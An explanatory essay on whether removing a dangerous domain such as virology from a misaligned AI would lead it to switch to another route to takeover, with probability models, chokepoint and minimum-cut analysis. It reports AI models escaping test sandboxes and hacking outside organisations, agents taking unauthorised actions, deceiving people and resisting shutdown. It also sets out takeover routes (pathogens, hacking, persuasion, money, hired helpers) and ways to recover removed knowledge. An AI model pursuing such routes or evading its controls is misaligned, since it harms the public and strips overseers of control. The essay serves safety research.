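# If One Dangerous Capability Is Removed, Will a Misaligned AI Use Another?

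## What does it mean to remove a domain from an AI, and what is route substitution?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text and pick up dangerous knowledge in the process. Capability removal means trying to make a model unable to do something dangerous, rather than training it to refuse. Developers usually target a domain, meaning a field of knowledge and skill such as virology or computer hacking. Much of the research has focused on threats from human criminals and terrorists. A separate worry is that an AI system might one day act on its own against the people who run it. One objection to capability removal is that such an AI may use another dangerous skill if it loses the first. Route substitution is this switch from a preferred way of gaining power to a different one when the first is no longer available.

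### Misaligned AI and the pursuit of power

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) compares definitions based on a system's goals with definitions based on its behaviour. He points out that very mild cases qualify, such as an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea.

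Misalignment can arise by accident. Developers train many systems by rewarding them, and the reward may not match what the developers intended. In one of Thorstad's examples, a system was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top, so it learned to stand the red brick on end. A goal learned in one setting can also produce the wrong behavior in another. When keys became plentiful, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests.

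An AI with odd goals could become dangerous by seeking power, which here means the ability to bring about the outcomes it prefers. An AI built to prove theorems and an AI built to sell shoes would both get further with more money and more computers, and neither would get anywhere after someone had switched it off. Some means are useful for almost any end, which writers on the subject call instrumental convergence. The extreme case is takeover, in which an AI or a group of AIs gains lasting control over human affairs against human wishes. Paul Christiano's talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* uses "takeover" as shorthand for total human disempowerment.

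Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision theory to examine how much the usefulness of power tells us about what an AI would do. Suppose an observer knows nothing about an agent's final goals, and so treats its utility function (the scores it gives to possible outcomes) as a random draw that favours no outcome over any other. The agent chooses between two branches and takes the one with the higher expected score. If one branch offers every gamble available on the other and some more, the agent is more likely to take that branch.

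Tarsney also proves that many pairs of options have no such ranking, because different goals call for different sorts of power. An agent that likes most outcomes wants the power to avert the few bad ones, while an agent that dislikes most outcomes wants the power to secure the few good ones. This limit matters less for an AI with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, since with it the AI could bring about almost anything. That prospect would tempt most agents of this kind, unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up too much to try.

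Thorstad objects that an agent may not pursue something even if it would be useful. He writes that money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An argument from instrumental convergence to takeover therefore has to show that an AI would care so little about human disempowerment that it would accept it to gain power. Thorstad thinks the leading arguments do not show this. Tarsney does not claim to show it either, and leaves open whether real AI systems will have goals anything like a random draw. The worry about route substitution applies only to an AI that does have such goals, and concerns how much losing one domain would reduce its chances of takeover.

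Such an AI is hypothetical, though present systems have given some warning signs. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked into another company. Nine days later, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), about three cases in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. The models were doing a "capture the flag" exercise, in which they had to find secret information on another network, and their instructions wrongly said they had no internet access. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026), older models carried on after gathering evidence that they had reached the open internet, while the newest one stopped. Anthropic found these cases in a review of 141,006 test runs and saw no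 sign in them of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The cases are good evidence that the models can hack and that test environments can fail to contain them, but rather weak evidence about the models' motives.

Other signs bear more directly on motive. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* that the UK's AI Security Institute caught agents from both companies taking unauthorised actions in its tests, including one that tried to trick a person into running malicious code. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a paper from the research organisation LawZero, cites studies of deception and self-preservation in AI systems, and of models that resist shutdown while a task is unfinished. Resisting shutdown is a small-scale version of what instrumental convergence would predict, but it is still far from a plan to take over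 anything.

### Refusal training, unlearning and data filtering

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict text from a vast collection. Developers then train it further to shape its behavior. They can intervene at either stage, and their choice affects whether the model acquires dangerous knowledge at all.

Refusal training comes after pretraining. Developers show the model dangerous requests paired with refusals, or have people rate its answers and train it towards the kind people prefer. The model then helps with dangerous requests less often, but the knowledge stays in the model. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) calls this suppression, as distinct from removal. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets around the training, can restore access to a suppressed capability, for instance by presenting a harmful request as a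 lesson.

Unlearning removes knowledge from a trained model. The developer collects examples of what the model should forget, then adjusts the model until it does badly on that material and as well as before on everything else. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) sets the strict standard that the system should neither show nor retain the forgotten knowledge. One well-known method, from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. The method pushes these numbers towards a random pattern on hazardous text and holds them near their old values on ordinary text. It is often hard to tell whether the knowledge is really gone, and Siddiqui and colleagues cite several studies in which traces of it came back.

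Data filtering acts earlier: developers leave documents or passages on a subject out of the training data so that the model never learns them. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues built a two-step filter. A keyword list picked out documents with at least two suspect terms, and a small language model then classified each one as threat-related or ordinary biology. More than nine in ten documents passed the keyword check and skipped the second step, which kept computation low. However, harmless documents sometimes contain a dangerous passage, and throwing out the whole document wastes good text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) therefore filters individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. According to the same paper, most leading developers already do some basic filtering. Filtering needs to catch nearly everything that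 teaches the unwanted skill, which is hard when the same facts are used in both medicine and weapons. It tends to hold up better than unlearning when someone later retrains the model, and *DETER* (2026) reports that also suppressing the subject during pretraining makes it hold up better still.

A model trained to refuse is like a cook who knows a restaurant's secret sauce recipe but has promised not to share it. After unlearning, the model is like a cook who has forgotten the recipe, perhaps not completely. A model trained on filtered data is like a cook who never saw it. A persistent guest might persuade the first cook to share the recipe, but could not get it by pleading with a cook who never had it.

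### A human misuser and the model itself

Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that measures hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. It is meant to reduce the help that malicious people can get from a model. In this setting, the person already has a goal and uses the model for its expertise. If a terrorist is set on one particular weapon and lacks the skill to make it, a model without that knowledge is little use, even after a successful jailbreak. The terrorist has to look for help elsewhere and may well give up.

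In a misaligned AI, the goal and the expertise sit in the same system. In one respect, this makes removal more attractive than refusal training. Refusal training works on a model's dispositions, which are what has gone wrong in a misaligned AI, but an AI lacks the removed knowledge whatever its goals are. Siddiqui and colleagues make the related argument that developers should treat limits on capability as a separate aim from alignment and enforce them as hard limits regardless of context.

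The other change counts against removal. A terrorist who wants a particular weapon needs a particular domain, but an AI that wants power in general would be interested in virology only as a means, and it may not care which means it uses. A low score on a test of virology knowledge would then be reassuring about virology but weak evidence about whether the AI could gain power another way. Li and colleagues raise a version of this problem even for human misuse, because existing evaluations covered only a few specific pathways and a model could do badly on all of them while still being dangerous through another.

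Human groups and AIs differ here only in degree. Some human groups want to cause mass harm by any means they can find, and they would also switch to another route if one were removed. An AI might have only one route with any real prospect of success. In both cases, the likelihood of switching depends on how narrowly the goal specifies the means and how good the alternatives are.

### Substitution and recovery

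A route is a sequence of steps by which an AI could gain power, and it is usually named after the domain it relies on most. Five routes come up repeatedly in discussions of takeover. In the biological route, the AI uses or threatens to use a dangerous pathogen against the societies that could resist it. In the cyber route, it breaks into computer systems to copy itself, gain resources or disable the controls on it. In the persuasion route, it changes what people believe or want, from a single supervisor to a whole electorate, so that they give it what it is after. In the economic route, it earns or steals money and turns it into computing power, property and influence. In the human-helper route, it gets people to do what it cannot do itself by hiring, deceiving or coercing them.

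Suppose a developer has removed virology from a model. The AI could get around this by recovery, which means regaining the removed knowledge. It might work the knowledge out from what it still knows. Barez and colleagues warn that models may rebuild lost abilities in chemistry or cybersecurity by recombining harmless facts they still have. It might also look the knowledge up. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information when given it, as they would be with a search tool. Someone might retrain the model on virology, or the AI might turn to another AI or to a person who knows the subject.

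In route substitution, an AI that has lost its knowledge of virology pursues the same goal by other means, such as hacking or money. This differs from recovery, in which the AI tries to reconstruct the lost knowledge.

Recovery and substitution call for different remedies. Better filters, limits on search tools, and close monitoring of who can retrain the model all help prevent recovery. None of these prevents substitution, because even perfect and permanent removal of virology leaves the AI's hacking skills intact. Developers could therefore solve the whole technical problem of removal and still gain little safety against a misaligned AI.

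Some cases fall in between. An AI that hires a virologist has recovered the domain through a human. Barez and colleagues also describe a swap within a single domain, in which a model that has lost one method of making a harmful substance gets the same kind of result with other materials. The question of whether an AI will switch to a different domain arises only after a developer has removed all or much of the first one.

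Whether removal is worthwhile depends on the routes that remain. If they are few, or if they depend on chokepoints, steps that every workable route must pass through, then closing a route or blocking a shared step could greatly reduce an AI's chance of success. Fabien Roger's *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024) argues that removing virology and other knowledge that is hard to rediscover would probably lower the risk of takeover by early powerful systems. But if the routes are many and interchangeable, an AI without virology has nearly the same prospects as before. There are also cases in between, since a long list of routes could contain only one or two good ones, or consist mostly of different ways to reach the same shared step.

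## Why expect a blocked AI to find another way?

When an AI picks plans by how well they serve a goal, its reason for preferring one plan usually favours other plans too. If someone rules out the preferred plan, the AI may choose a very similar one. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment, draws from this a general warning about correcting an AI by forbidding one thing at a time. The article predates today's language models and concerns forbidden plans rather than missing skills, so applying it to capability removal requires some care.

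### The nearest unblocked strategy

Suppose an AI scores every plan it can think of and carries out the one with the highest score. Its programmers dislike the top plan, X, so they add a penalty that lowers the score of anything they recognise as X. The AI then chooses the best plan that doesn't trigger the penalty. Often this is X′, which is nearly the same as X but falls just outside the programmers' definition. For example, suppose giving people heroin scores 90, giving them cocaine scores 88 and telling them jokes scores 5. A penalty of 100 on heroin works as written and lowers its score to −10, but the AI then chooses cocaine, which still scores far higher than jokes.

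Arbital's main example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers are pleased and give it more computing power. It then understands the world better and thinks of giving people heroin. The programmers catch the plan in time and add a penalty of 100 points for any event in which the AI administers heroin. The AI gets slightly smarter and plans to use cocaine. The programmers penalise every drug on the official schedule of prohibited drugs, and the AI considers inventing one that isn't listed.

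After some work, the programmers broaden the ban to cover the AI forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug. The AI now plans to build a separate machine to administer heroin, which would not count as the AI doing it. They extend the ban to machines in general, and the AI plans to pay humans to do it. They extend the ban again to any involuntary use of drugs that produce happiness, taking care that the AI does not try to shut down the nicer parts of psychiatric hospitals. The AI then plans an advertising campaign to get people to take heroin voluntarily. They penalise that as well, and the AI goes back to taking out the garbage.

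All seems well until the AI becomes able to stop the programmers from editing its goal. It then notices that it could alter people's brains so that they produce extreme levels of natural opiates, and that it could look after the twitching bodies.

Every patch in the story worked against the plans the AI could think of at the time, but the problem returned whenever the AI became more capable and had more plans to choose from. Good behaviour after a patch is therefore only weak evidence of how a more capable version would behave. Arbital says the story might end better if the AI kept checking new plans with its users and never deceived them, but advises against counting on this.

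### When the argument applies

The argument has three preconditions. The AI must be searching for plans that meet some criterion, so that when X is unavailable it can find an X′ that also meets that criterion. The domain must be so rich that nobody can be sure they have described all of X's relevant neighbours. And the programmers must lack an exact specification of what is valuable in that domain, because otherwise they could tell the AI to avoid everything of low value.

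The real world offers close substitutes for a forbidden option that a game as simple as tic-tac-toe lacks. If a tic-tac-toe player hates playing in the centre, checking the other eight squares shows that none works almost like the centre. But someone who forbids heroin still has to worry about other chemicals, and about ways to get the same effect without a drug.

Chess is too complicated for players to identify every winning move, but its rules define exactly which final positions count as a win. A chess program can work from that definition, so its programmers do not need to keep adding patches about which positions are good. Even a search that is not sensible can produce a near replacement for a forbidden move. Arbital gives the example of an early, clumsy program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If its programmers forbid this, it may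 well move the queen to the left edge for the same reason.

### From penalties to missing abilities

The programmers in the happiness story change how the AI scores its plans, while removing a capability limits what the AI can do without changing the scores. After the programmers penalize giving people heroin, the AI could still do it but ranks the plan low. After developers remove a power-seeking AI's virology capability, it might still rank a successful biological attack highly, but it would probably fail if it tried one.

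An AI that wanted power before losing a dangerous capability would presumably still want it afterwards, and would still have its other skills. Barez and colleagues argue that a model's values emerge from its broader knowledge and capabilities, and that removing particular pieces of knowledge cannot reliably alter them. The precondition about values also holds more or less automatically, because developers who could specify everything of value, and get an AI to adopt it, would not have a misaligned AI.

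Arbital's claim that the next plan will be close to the blocked one does not carry over to removing a capability. Switching from heroin to cocaine was easy because both plans need the same skills and the ban covered only what its definition included. Removing virology makes every plan that depends on virology harder, whatever it is called, so it eliminates most of the similar plans along with the original, though some may remain if the removal is incomplete. The AI may then turn to hacking, but only if it is good at hacking, which takes different knowledge and meets different defences. Nothing in Arbital's argument guarantees that hacking would work nearly as well.

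The AI might also give up. In the second essay of his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes an AI deciding whether to "go rogue" by comparing its best rogue option with its best option for behaving well. The choice depends on how likely the rogue plan is to succeed, how much the AI wants the power it would gain, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to gain it, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it is with behaving well. His example is an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, and would have to live on the run afterwards.

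Now suppose she loses the ability to hack. She could look for another way to steal, such as forging invoices, but if that would almost certainly get her caught, she may well choose to keep her job and salary instead. The company would then be safe from her even though her motives hadn't changed. Removing a capability could protect people from an AI in the same way, even if the AI had many other plans available, as long as none were worth trying from its point of view. Carlsmith's *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025) lists unlearning among the possible ways to restrict an AI's options while its motives stay fixed.

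He uses "superintelligence" to mean an AI that is vastly better than humans at all cognitive tasks, so developers cannot remove a major skill and still have a superintelligence. Removal therefore matters most for earlier and weaker systems, though he adds that even among superintelligences it could matter how good each one is at hacking or persuasion compared with the defences it faces.

In an earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* (2024), Carlsmith discusses the claim that an AI with a firm rule against lying or killing would find a way to take over without breaking the rule. He thinks the claim relies heavily on the assumption that the AI can take over very easily and in a very wide variety of ways. If it could succeed in only a few ways, such as hacking data centres or lying to people, its alternative plans would be easier to block. His point is about an AI's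 inhibitions, but it applies at least as well to its abilities.

So the doubtful precondition is richness, the assumption that the AI has many other routes. There are countless ways to trick a person or break into a computer, and no developer could list them all. But if we count whole domains, such as deception or hacking, the list of workable routes might be short enough to go through one by one, which would make the problem a little more like tic-tac-toe. It would be hard to know that the list was complete, though. Carlsmith's main worry about restricting an AI's options is that advanced systems may use strategies that humans could not have thought of, or could not recognise while they were happening.

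### Learning the point of a patch

Perhaps an AI could learn what a series of patches has in common. Imagine a cleaning robot that rushes through its work and breaks a white vase. Its programmers tell it not to break white vases, and next time it breaks a blue one. They could keep adding a rule for each colour, but it would be much better if the robot worked out from the first few corrections that it should not break vases. Even the rule about white vases takes some generalising, since the robot has to apply it in every room and every kind of light. The hope is that, with enough varied examples, an AI could infer rules on quite different subjects, such as not imprisoning small children. One danger is that it would instead learn to manipulate the people who write the patches.

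Arbital predicts that a set of examples labelled by humans would leave out some of what matters, and that the AI would find the gap once it had more options. "Poisonous" is a single word to a human, but the set of molecules it covers has an extremely complicated shape. Similarly, "make people happy, but not in a weird way" sounds like a simple instruction to people who already share the values behind it.

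Language models have made the optimistic view more plausible. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons, although nothing in the stated aim ruled this out. This is good evidence that models can infer unstated limits, but much weaker evidence about what they would do, because a misaligned AI that understood human values could give the same answer.

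Training also tends to generalise in unintended ways. Siddiqui and colleagues note that models trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes refuse harmless ones too, and that reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, may misjudge situations their own training did not cover. A patch can therefore change behaviour far beyond the original example and still fail in the case that matters.

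None of this helps much if the developer only removes capabilities. A correction shows a model what people object to. A model that was never trained on virology has not been shown this, and it cannot infer from the gap in its knowledge that it should avoid hacking. To teach the AI a lesson that covers other routes, developers have to train its motives separately, and this may not have worked on a misaligned AI.

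Arbital favors lists of permitted strategies over lists of forbidden ones. If an AI may only use kinds of plan that people have approved, it may not use a new kind, however clever, until someone approves it. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a similar approach to training data. In data curation, unlike filtering, developers start with the skills they want and gather material that teaches them. A model that had learned only a few approved subjects would have few routes to power.

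It would also be much less useful, which is the main obstacle. Siddiqui and colleagues say that curation cannot cover every capability developers might want or want to avoid. Developers commonly use curation after pretraining, with small sets of high-quality examples, when a general model has already learned a great deal from its other training data. Permitted lists look more practical for specialised systems, or for limiting what a general model may do, than for limiting what it may know.

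### Would an AI pursue power so persistently?

Paul Christiano, in a comment on the Arbital article, doubted that anyone would build an AI like the one in the happiness story. He thought a system that maximises something minus a list of penalties for bad solutions looked hopeless from the start, and he expected sensible developers to try other designs. The article's author replied that other designs would probably also end up searching for the best option in a rich domain. Today's language models fit Christiano's view fairly well, since nobody writes a goal into them as a formula. But people disagree about whether these models could still come to pursue power and keep pursuing it after a setback.

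Besides his bank-robbery objection to instrumental convergence, Thorstad takes on a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, which seems to show that most agents would avoid being switched off. In their model an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. The power of a state s measures how well the agent can expect to do from there:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

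Here V(s) is the best total reward the agent can get starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which does not count towards power over the future. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards matter, and E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. Turner and colleagues proved that if state A offers a copy of every option available from state B, then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards make A more powerful than B as make it less powerful. An agent can't leave the switched-off state, so that state tends to have low power.

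Thorstad replies that we learn little about a trained agent by considering shuffled rewards. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If the values he places on those two acts were swapped, he would rob her, but it does not follow that he could easily have become a robber. He also imagines replacing the off switch with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that agents will tend to go there. A clever agent would presumably see that this is not very different from being switched off, but in that case counting options is a poor way to predict what the agent will do.

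Philosophers still disagree about instrumental convergence. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work, maintain that it suggests AIs will seek power and self-preservation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends a version of the idea against Dmitri Gallow, who argues that randomly chosen desires only bias an agent towards certain choices. The paper concedes that knowing an incentive's direction but not its size does not give a prediction. That seems right, and fits Tarsney's conclusion that the instrumental convergence claim contains some truth but may predict little.

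These doubts apply equally to every route. An AI that refused on moral grounds to hack its way to power would presumably not use a pathogen either, so developers would not need to remove its virology capability. Thorstad's criticism is a reason to think a power-seeking AI is less likely, but not a reason to think that such an AI would stop at the first obstacle. An AI with partial scruples is a harder case, because if it were willing to lie but not to kill, removing its virology capability might only take away a plan it would never have used.

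Another reason for doubt is that AI systems may be too inconsistent to pursue any goal for long. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by running models on the same task many times, usually at least 30. They split the errors into bias, the part that stays the same from run to run, and variance, the part that changes. A student who always picks the same wrong answer has high bias, while one who picks a different wrong answer each time has high variance. They measured incoherence on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of total error that comes from variance.

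Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. They conclude that future AIs may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

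*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) objects that the paper slides from the technical meaning of "incoherence" to the ordinary one, and *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* holds that the experiments do not settle the conclusion. Harder questions also take longer, which complicates the result. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this, and they give a fairly good answer: they found the same pattern when they compared longer and shorter attempts at a single question. The larger problem is inferring how a model would pursue goals from its wrong answers. Getting a physics question wrong in five different ways shows that a model is unsure about physics, but it is weak evidence about whether the model would stick to an aim it had. Hägele and colleagues also found that combining several attempts made the errors more coherent, and an AI could combine attempts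 itself.

*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the best-known reason to expect a blocked AI to persist. Long real-world projects keep running into surprises. A system that switched to a new target at each surprise would never finish, so a system that does finish must keep returning to the same target. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", and makes no claim about feelings. People might start to say that a blender wanted apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples. AI systems were poor at long projects when he wrote, but they have improved a great deal since. Carlsmith similarly argues that companies want AIs that can carry out a week of programming or run a business, which takes coherent planning.

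For an AI like this, a missing skill is one more obstacle to get around. The argument does not show that its target would be power, or that it would pursue its target by any means available. A reviewer of Soares's essay points out that an AI could want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, as many people do. Carlsmith adds that many useful tasks are too short for seeking power to be worthwhile.

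Still, incoherence offers little protection against an AI switching to another dangerous capability. A biological attack would itself be a long project with many setbacks, so an AI too incoherent to change plans after losing its knowledge of virology would probably have been too incoherent to finish the attack. Removing that knowledge looks more useful against the accidents that Hägele and colleagues predict. An AI that never learned dangerous biological instructions cannot easily give them out by accident, and because such a mistake serves no goal, the AI has no reason to look for a substitute.

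## How much does closing one route lower the risk?

Losing virology hurts a power-seeking AI only to the extent that its other routes are worse. Suppose the AI has n routes to takeover and that route i would succeed with probability pᵢ. If it has one attempt and picks its best route, its chance of success is

max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

When developers close the best route, the AI moves to the second best, and the risk falls by the difference between their chances of success. The residual share is the best remaining route's chance of success divided by that of the best route before removal. It is 1 if removal did not lower the risk and 0 if no route remains. The probabilities below are illustrative because real ones would be very hard to estimate.

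### The best route and the runner-up

An AI might have five closely matched routes, with chances of success of 0.10, 0.08, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. Removing the domain behind the best route leaves the next best, at 0.08, so the residual share is 0.8. If that domain is medicine, the developers may have made the model noticeably worse at it while removing only a fifth of the risk.

Another AI might have one standout route at 0.10 and four others at 0.01. The same removal leaves 0.01, a residual share of 0.1, so the risk falls by nine-tenths. Both AIs have five routes and the same best chance, so counting routes would not distinguish them. Further removals also affect them differently. With closely matched routes, removing a second domain lowers the chance to 0.05, and removing a third lowers it to 0.03. With one standout route, the second, third and fourth removals don't lower the risk any further,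 because a route at 0.01 always remains.

An AI might also get to try every route. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one tells us nothing about the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

| | Closely matched routes | One standout route |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, before and after removal | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.10 → 0.01 |
| Share of the risk that remains | 0.8 | 0.1 |
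| Every route tried, before and after removal | 0.25 → 0.17 | 0.14 → 0.04 |
| Share of the risk that remains | 0.67 | 0.29 |

Closing one of several closely matched routes lowers the risk somewhat more if the AI can try every route than if it can try only one, because the AI loses an attempt instead of switching to another route. Closing a standout route lowers the risk less than it would if the AI had only one attempt, because the small chances of success on the other four routes add up.

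Researchers who study terrorism have worked on much the same problem. Bier and Gutfraind (2019), in *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience*, call a system "defensible" if a modest investment would greatly reduce the damage from an attack. They measure this as

D = (V(a,b) − V(a,0)) / U

where U is the value of the system before any attack, and V(a,b) is the value that survives when the attacker strikes a targets and the defender has protected b of them. One of their examples uses estimates of the property that terrorists would destroy in ten American urban areas, worth $719 million in total. With no defences, the attacker strikes New York and destroys $413 million. If the defender protects New York, the attacker moves to Chicago and destroys $115 million. The attacker has switched targets, but the damage is only 28% of what it would have been.

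Bier and Gutfraind also made up a list of ten targets with similar values, starting at 719 and 712. Protecting the most valuable one reduces the damage by about 1%. Defensibility, averaged over protecting one to ten targets, was 53% for the property losses and about 2.5% for the similar targets. The similar targets were easier to defend against random disruption, such as accidents (5.9%), than against a deliberate attacker (2.5%), because protecting one target does not redirect an accident to the next. When defensibility is low, Bier and Gutfraind suggest spending the money on something else, such as deterrence or emergency response.

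### Shared steps

Most plans take several steps. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) models attacks on computer systems by combining steps in series, where the attacker has to complete all of them in order, and steps in parallel, where completing any one is enough. Blocking one step in a series therefore blocks the whole series, but if one of several parallel steps is blocked, the attacker can still try the others. When steps in series are independent, their chances of success multiply, so a series of three steps with a 0.5 chance each has a 0.125 chance of success.

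An AI can switch between routes to takeover because any one of them is enough. Developers would do better to find a step that every route needs. Suppose every route starts with the same step, which succeeds with probability q = 0.5, and the rest of each route succeeds with probability 0.20, 0.16, 0.10, 0.06 or 0.04. Multiplying these by q gives the five closely matched routes from before. If developers make the shared step twice as hard, so that q falls to 0.25, every route's chance of success halves and the best route's falls to 0.05, compared with 0.08 if they had removed the best route instead. The AI also cannot undo the loss by switching, because the chance of success has halved on every other route too.

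Removing a route can lower the risk more than hardening a shared step. When one route stands out, halving q leaves a risk of 0.05, whereas removing that route leaves 0.01. In general, removing the best route lowers the risk as much as multiplying q by the residual share. To match removal, developers would have to make the shared step a fifth less likely to succeed when the routes are closely matched, and nine-tenths less likely when one stands out. They could also combine the two measures. With closely matched routes, halving q and removing the best route would leave a risk of 0.04.

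The difficulty of the shared step also affects how much removing a capability lowers the risk. Suppose q is only 0.10, but the chances of completing the rest of each route are 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each route taken alone has the same chance of success as before. But if the AI can try all the routes after completing the shared step, its overall chance is 0.10 before removal and 0.094 afterwards. Almost all the difficulty is in the shared step, so an AI that completes it will probably succeed with or without virology.

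An analyst can easily misjudge risk by overlooking a step that several attack routes share. In an example from Tan and colleagues, an attacker can take a slow but certain path, or get past a single barrier to reach twenty quick options, each with a 10% chance of working. An attack's score depends on how soon it succeeds, and can also be read as the chance of finishing before the defender notices. The slow path scores 0.082, and it looks best if an analyst models the barrier as twenty separate barriers, one for each option. But the attacker only has to get past the barrier once, and a plan that uses this scores 0.177, so the analyst would have underestimated the danger by more than half. A shared step is a good place to block an attacker, but an attacker who gets past it can easily switch between the remaining options.

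### The minimum cut

Real plans can branch and rejoin, and it may not be obvious which steps to block. Mathematicians describe such a plan as a network whose links are the steps between a starting point and a goal. A cut is a set of steps whose removal blocks every path from start to goal, and a minimum cut is the smallest such set. If five routes all pass through one step, blocking that step is enough. If only three pass through it and the other two share no steps with any other route, developers have to block three steps, the shared one and one on each of the separate routes. Karl Menger proved in 1927 that the size of the minimum cut equals the largest number of paths that can be chosen with no step in common. The number of routes that share no steps therefore matters more than the total number of routes.

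Military planners have used this idea. *On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems* (Schrijver, 2012) describes a secret 1955 report to the US Air Force on how to disrupt the Soviet railways, written by T. E. Harris and the retired general F. S. Ross. They drew the network of the western Soviet Union and Eastern Europe as 44 districts joined by 105 links. They found that it could carry at most 163,000 tons from the Soviet Union to Eastern Europe, and that a set of links with exactly that combined capacity formed "the bottleneck". Harris and Ross criticised specialists who treated the network as a collection of separate through lines, because even if bombers disabled every one of those lines, trains might get through by combining pieces of different lines. An AI might similarly combine parts of routes that developers had considered separately, for example by using stolen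 money to hire people for work it could no longer do itself.

The comparison with a railway is limited because a railway at half capacity still delivers half the freight, while an AI needs only one route to succeed. Leaving one good route open could therefore undo most of the benefit of closing the others.

Blocking is also rarely complete, so defenders have to decide where to spend a limited budget. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009) considers an attacker who wants only one thing, such as a hospital's medical records. The best defence then puts the whole budget into the minimum cut, the narrowest point on the way to the target. But if the attacker also gains something from breaking into a web server on the way to a database, the best defence in the paper's example splits the budget equally between the two. An AI seeking power may well gain from partial success too, since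 money or extra computers would be useful even if it got no further. Developers would then have reason to guard the early steps as well as the minimum cut.

### When an attempt is worth making

So far the AI has always made an attempt, but Carlsmith's comparison of rogue and non-rogue options leaves room for it to cooperate instead. He makes the comparison in words. For an AI that weighs outcomes by their probability, it gives a simple threshold. Let G be the value to the AI of a successful takeover, F the value of a failed attempt and C the value of continuing to cooperate. An attempt with success chance p is worth pG + (1 − p)F on average. The AI prefers it to cooperation when

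pG + (1 − p)F > C

which rearranges to

p > p\* = (C − F)/(G − F)

Carlsmith's factors fit into these three values. G is higher for an AI that wants power more and lower for one that dislikes what it would have to do to get it. Fear of failure lowers F, and satisfaction with ordinary work raises C.

Suppose G = 100, F = 0 and C = 9, so that p\* = 0.09. An AI with the closely matched routes would attempt the best one, which has a 0.10 chance of success, because the attempt is worth 10 to it and cooperation is worth 9. If developers remove that route, the next one is worth only 8, so the AI cooperates. The risk from this AI falls from 0.10 to zero even though the residual share is 0.8, because the substitute is nearly as good as the original but its chance of success is below p\*.

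In this example, removal changes the decision only because p\* falls in the narrow range between 0.08 and 0.10. If C were 5, the AI would make the attempt either way, and if C were 12, it would never have made one. When one route is much better than the others, the range runs from 0.01 to 0.10, so removing that route is much more likely to change the decision.

Developers would not know p\*. If they treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the chance that the AI would try its 0.10 route and succeed would be 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. After removal, it would be 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064, or 64% of the original risk. The remaining risk is the square of the residual share (0.8) because removal makes an attempt both less likely to happen and less likely to succeed. With one standout route, 1% of the risk would remain.

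That calculation is probably too optimistic about the most dangerous AIs. If an AI wanted power so much that G was 10,000, p\* would be 0.0009, and it would find every one of the routes above worth trying. Removing a route would lower its chance of success but wouldn't deter it from trying. Deterrence works better on an AI with modest ambitions or a lot to lose, which is also where Carlsmith expects rewards for cooperation to work best. Removal and rewards support each other, because an AI with a worse best route needs less reward to cooperate. With G = 100 and F = 0, developers have to make cooperation worth at least 10 to an AI that has a 0.10 route, but only 8 once its best route is 0.08. In principle they could also lower F by punishing failed attempts, but Carlsmith is very wary of this for both moral and practical reasons.

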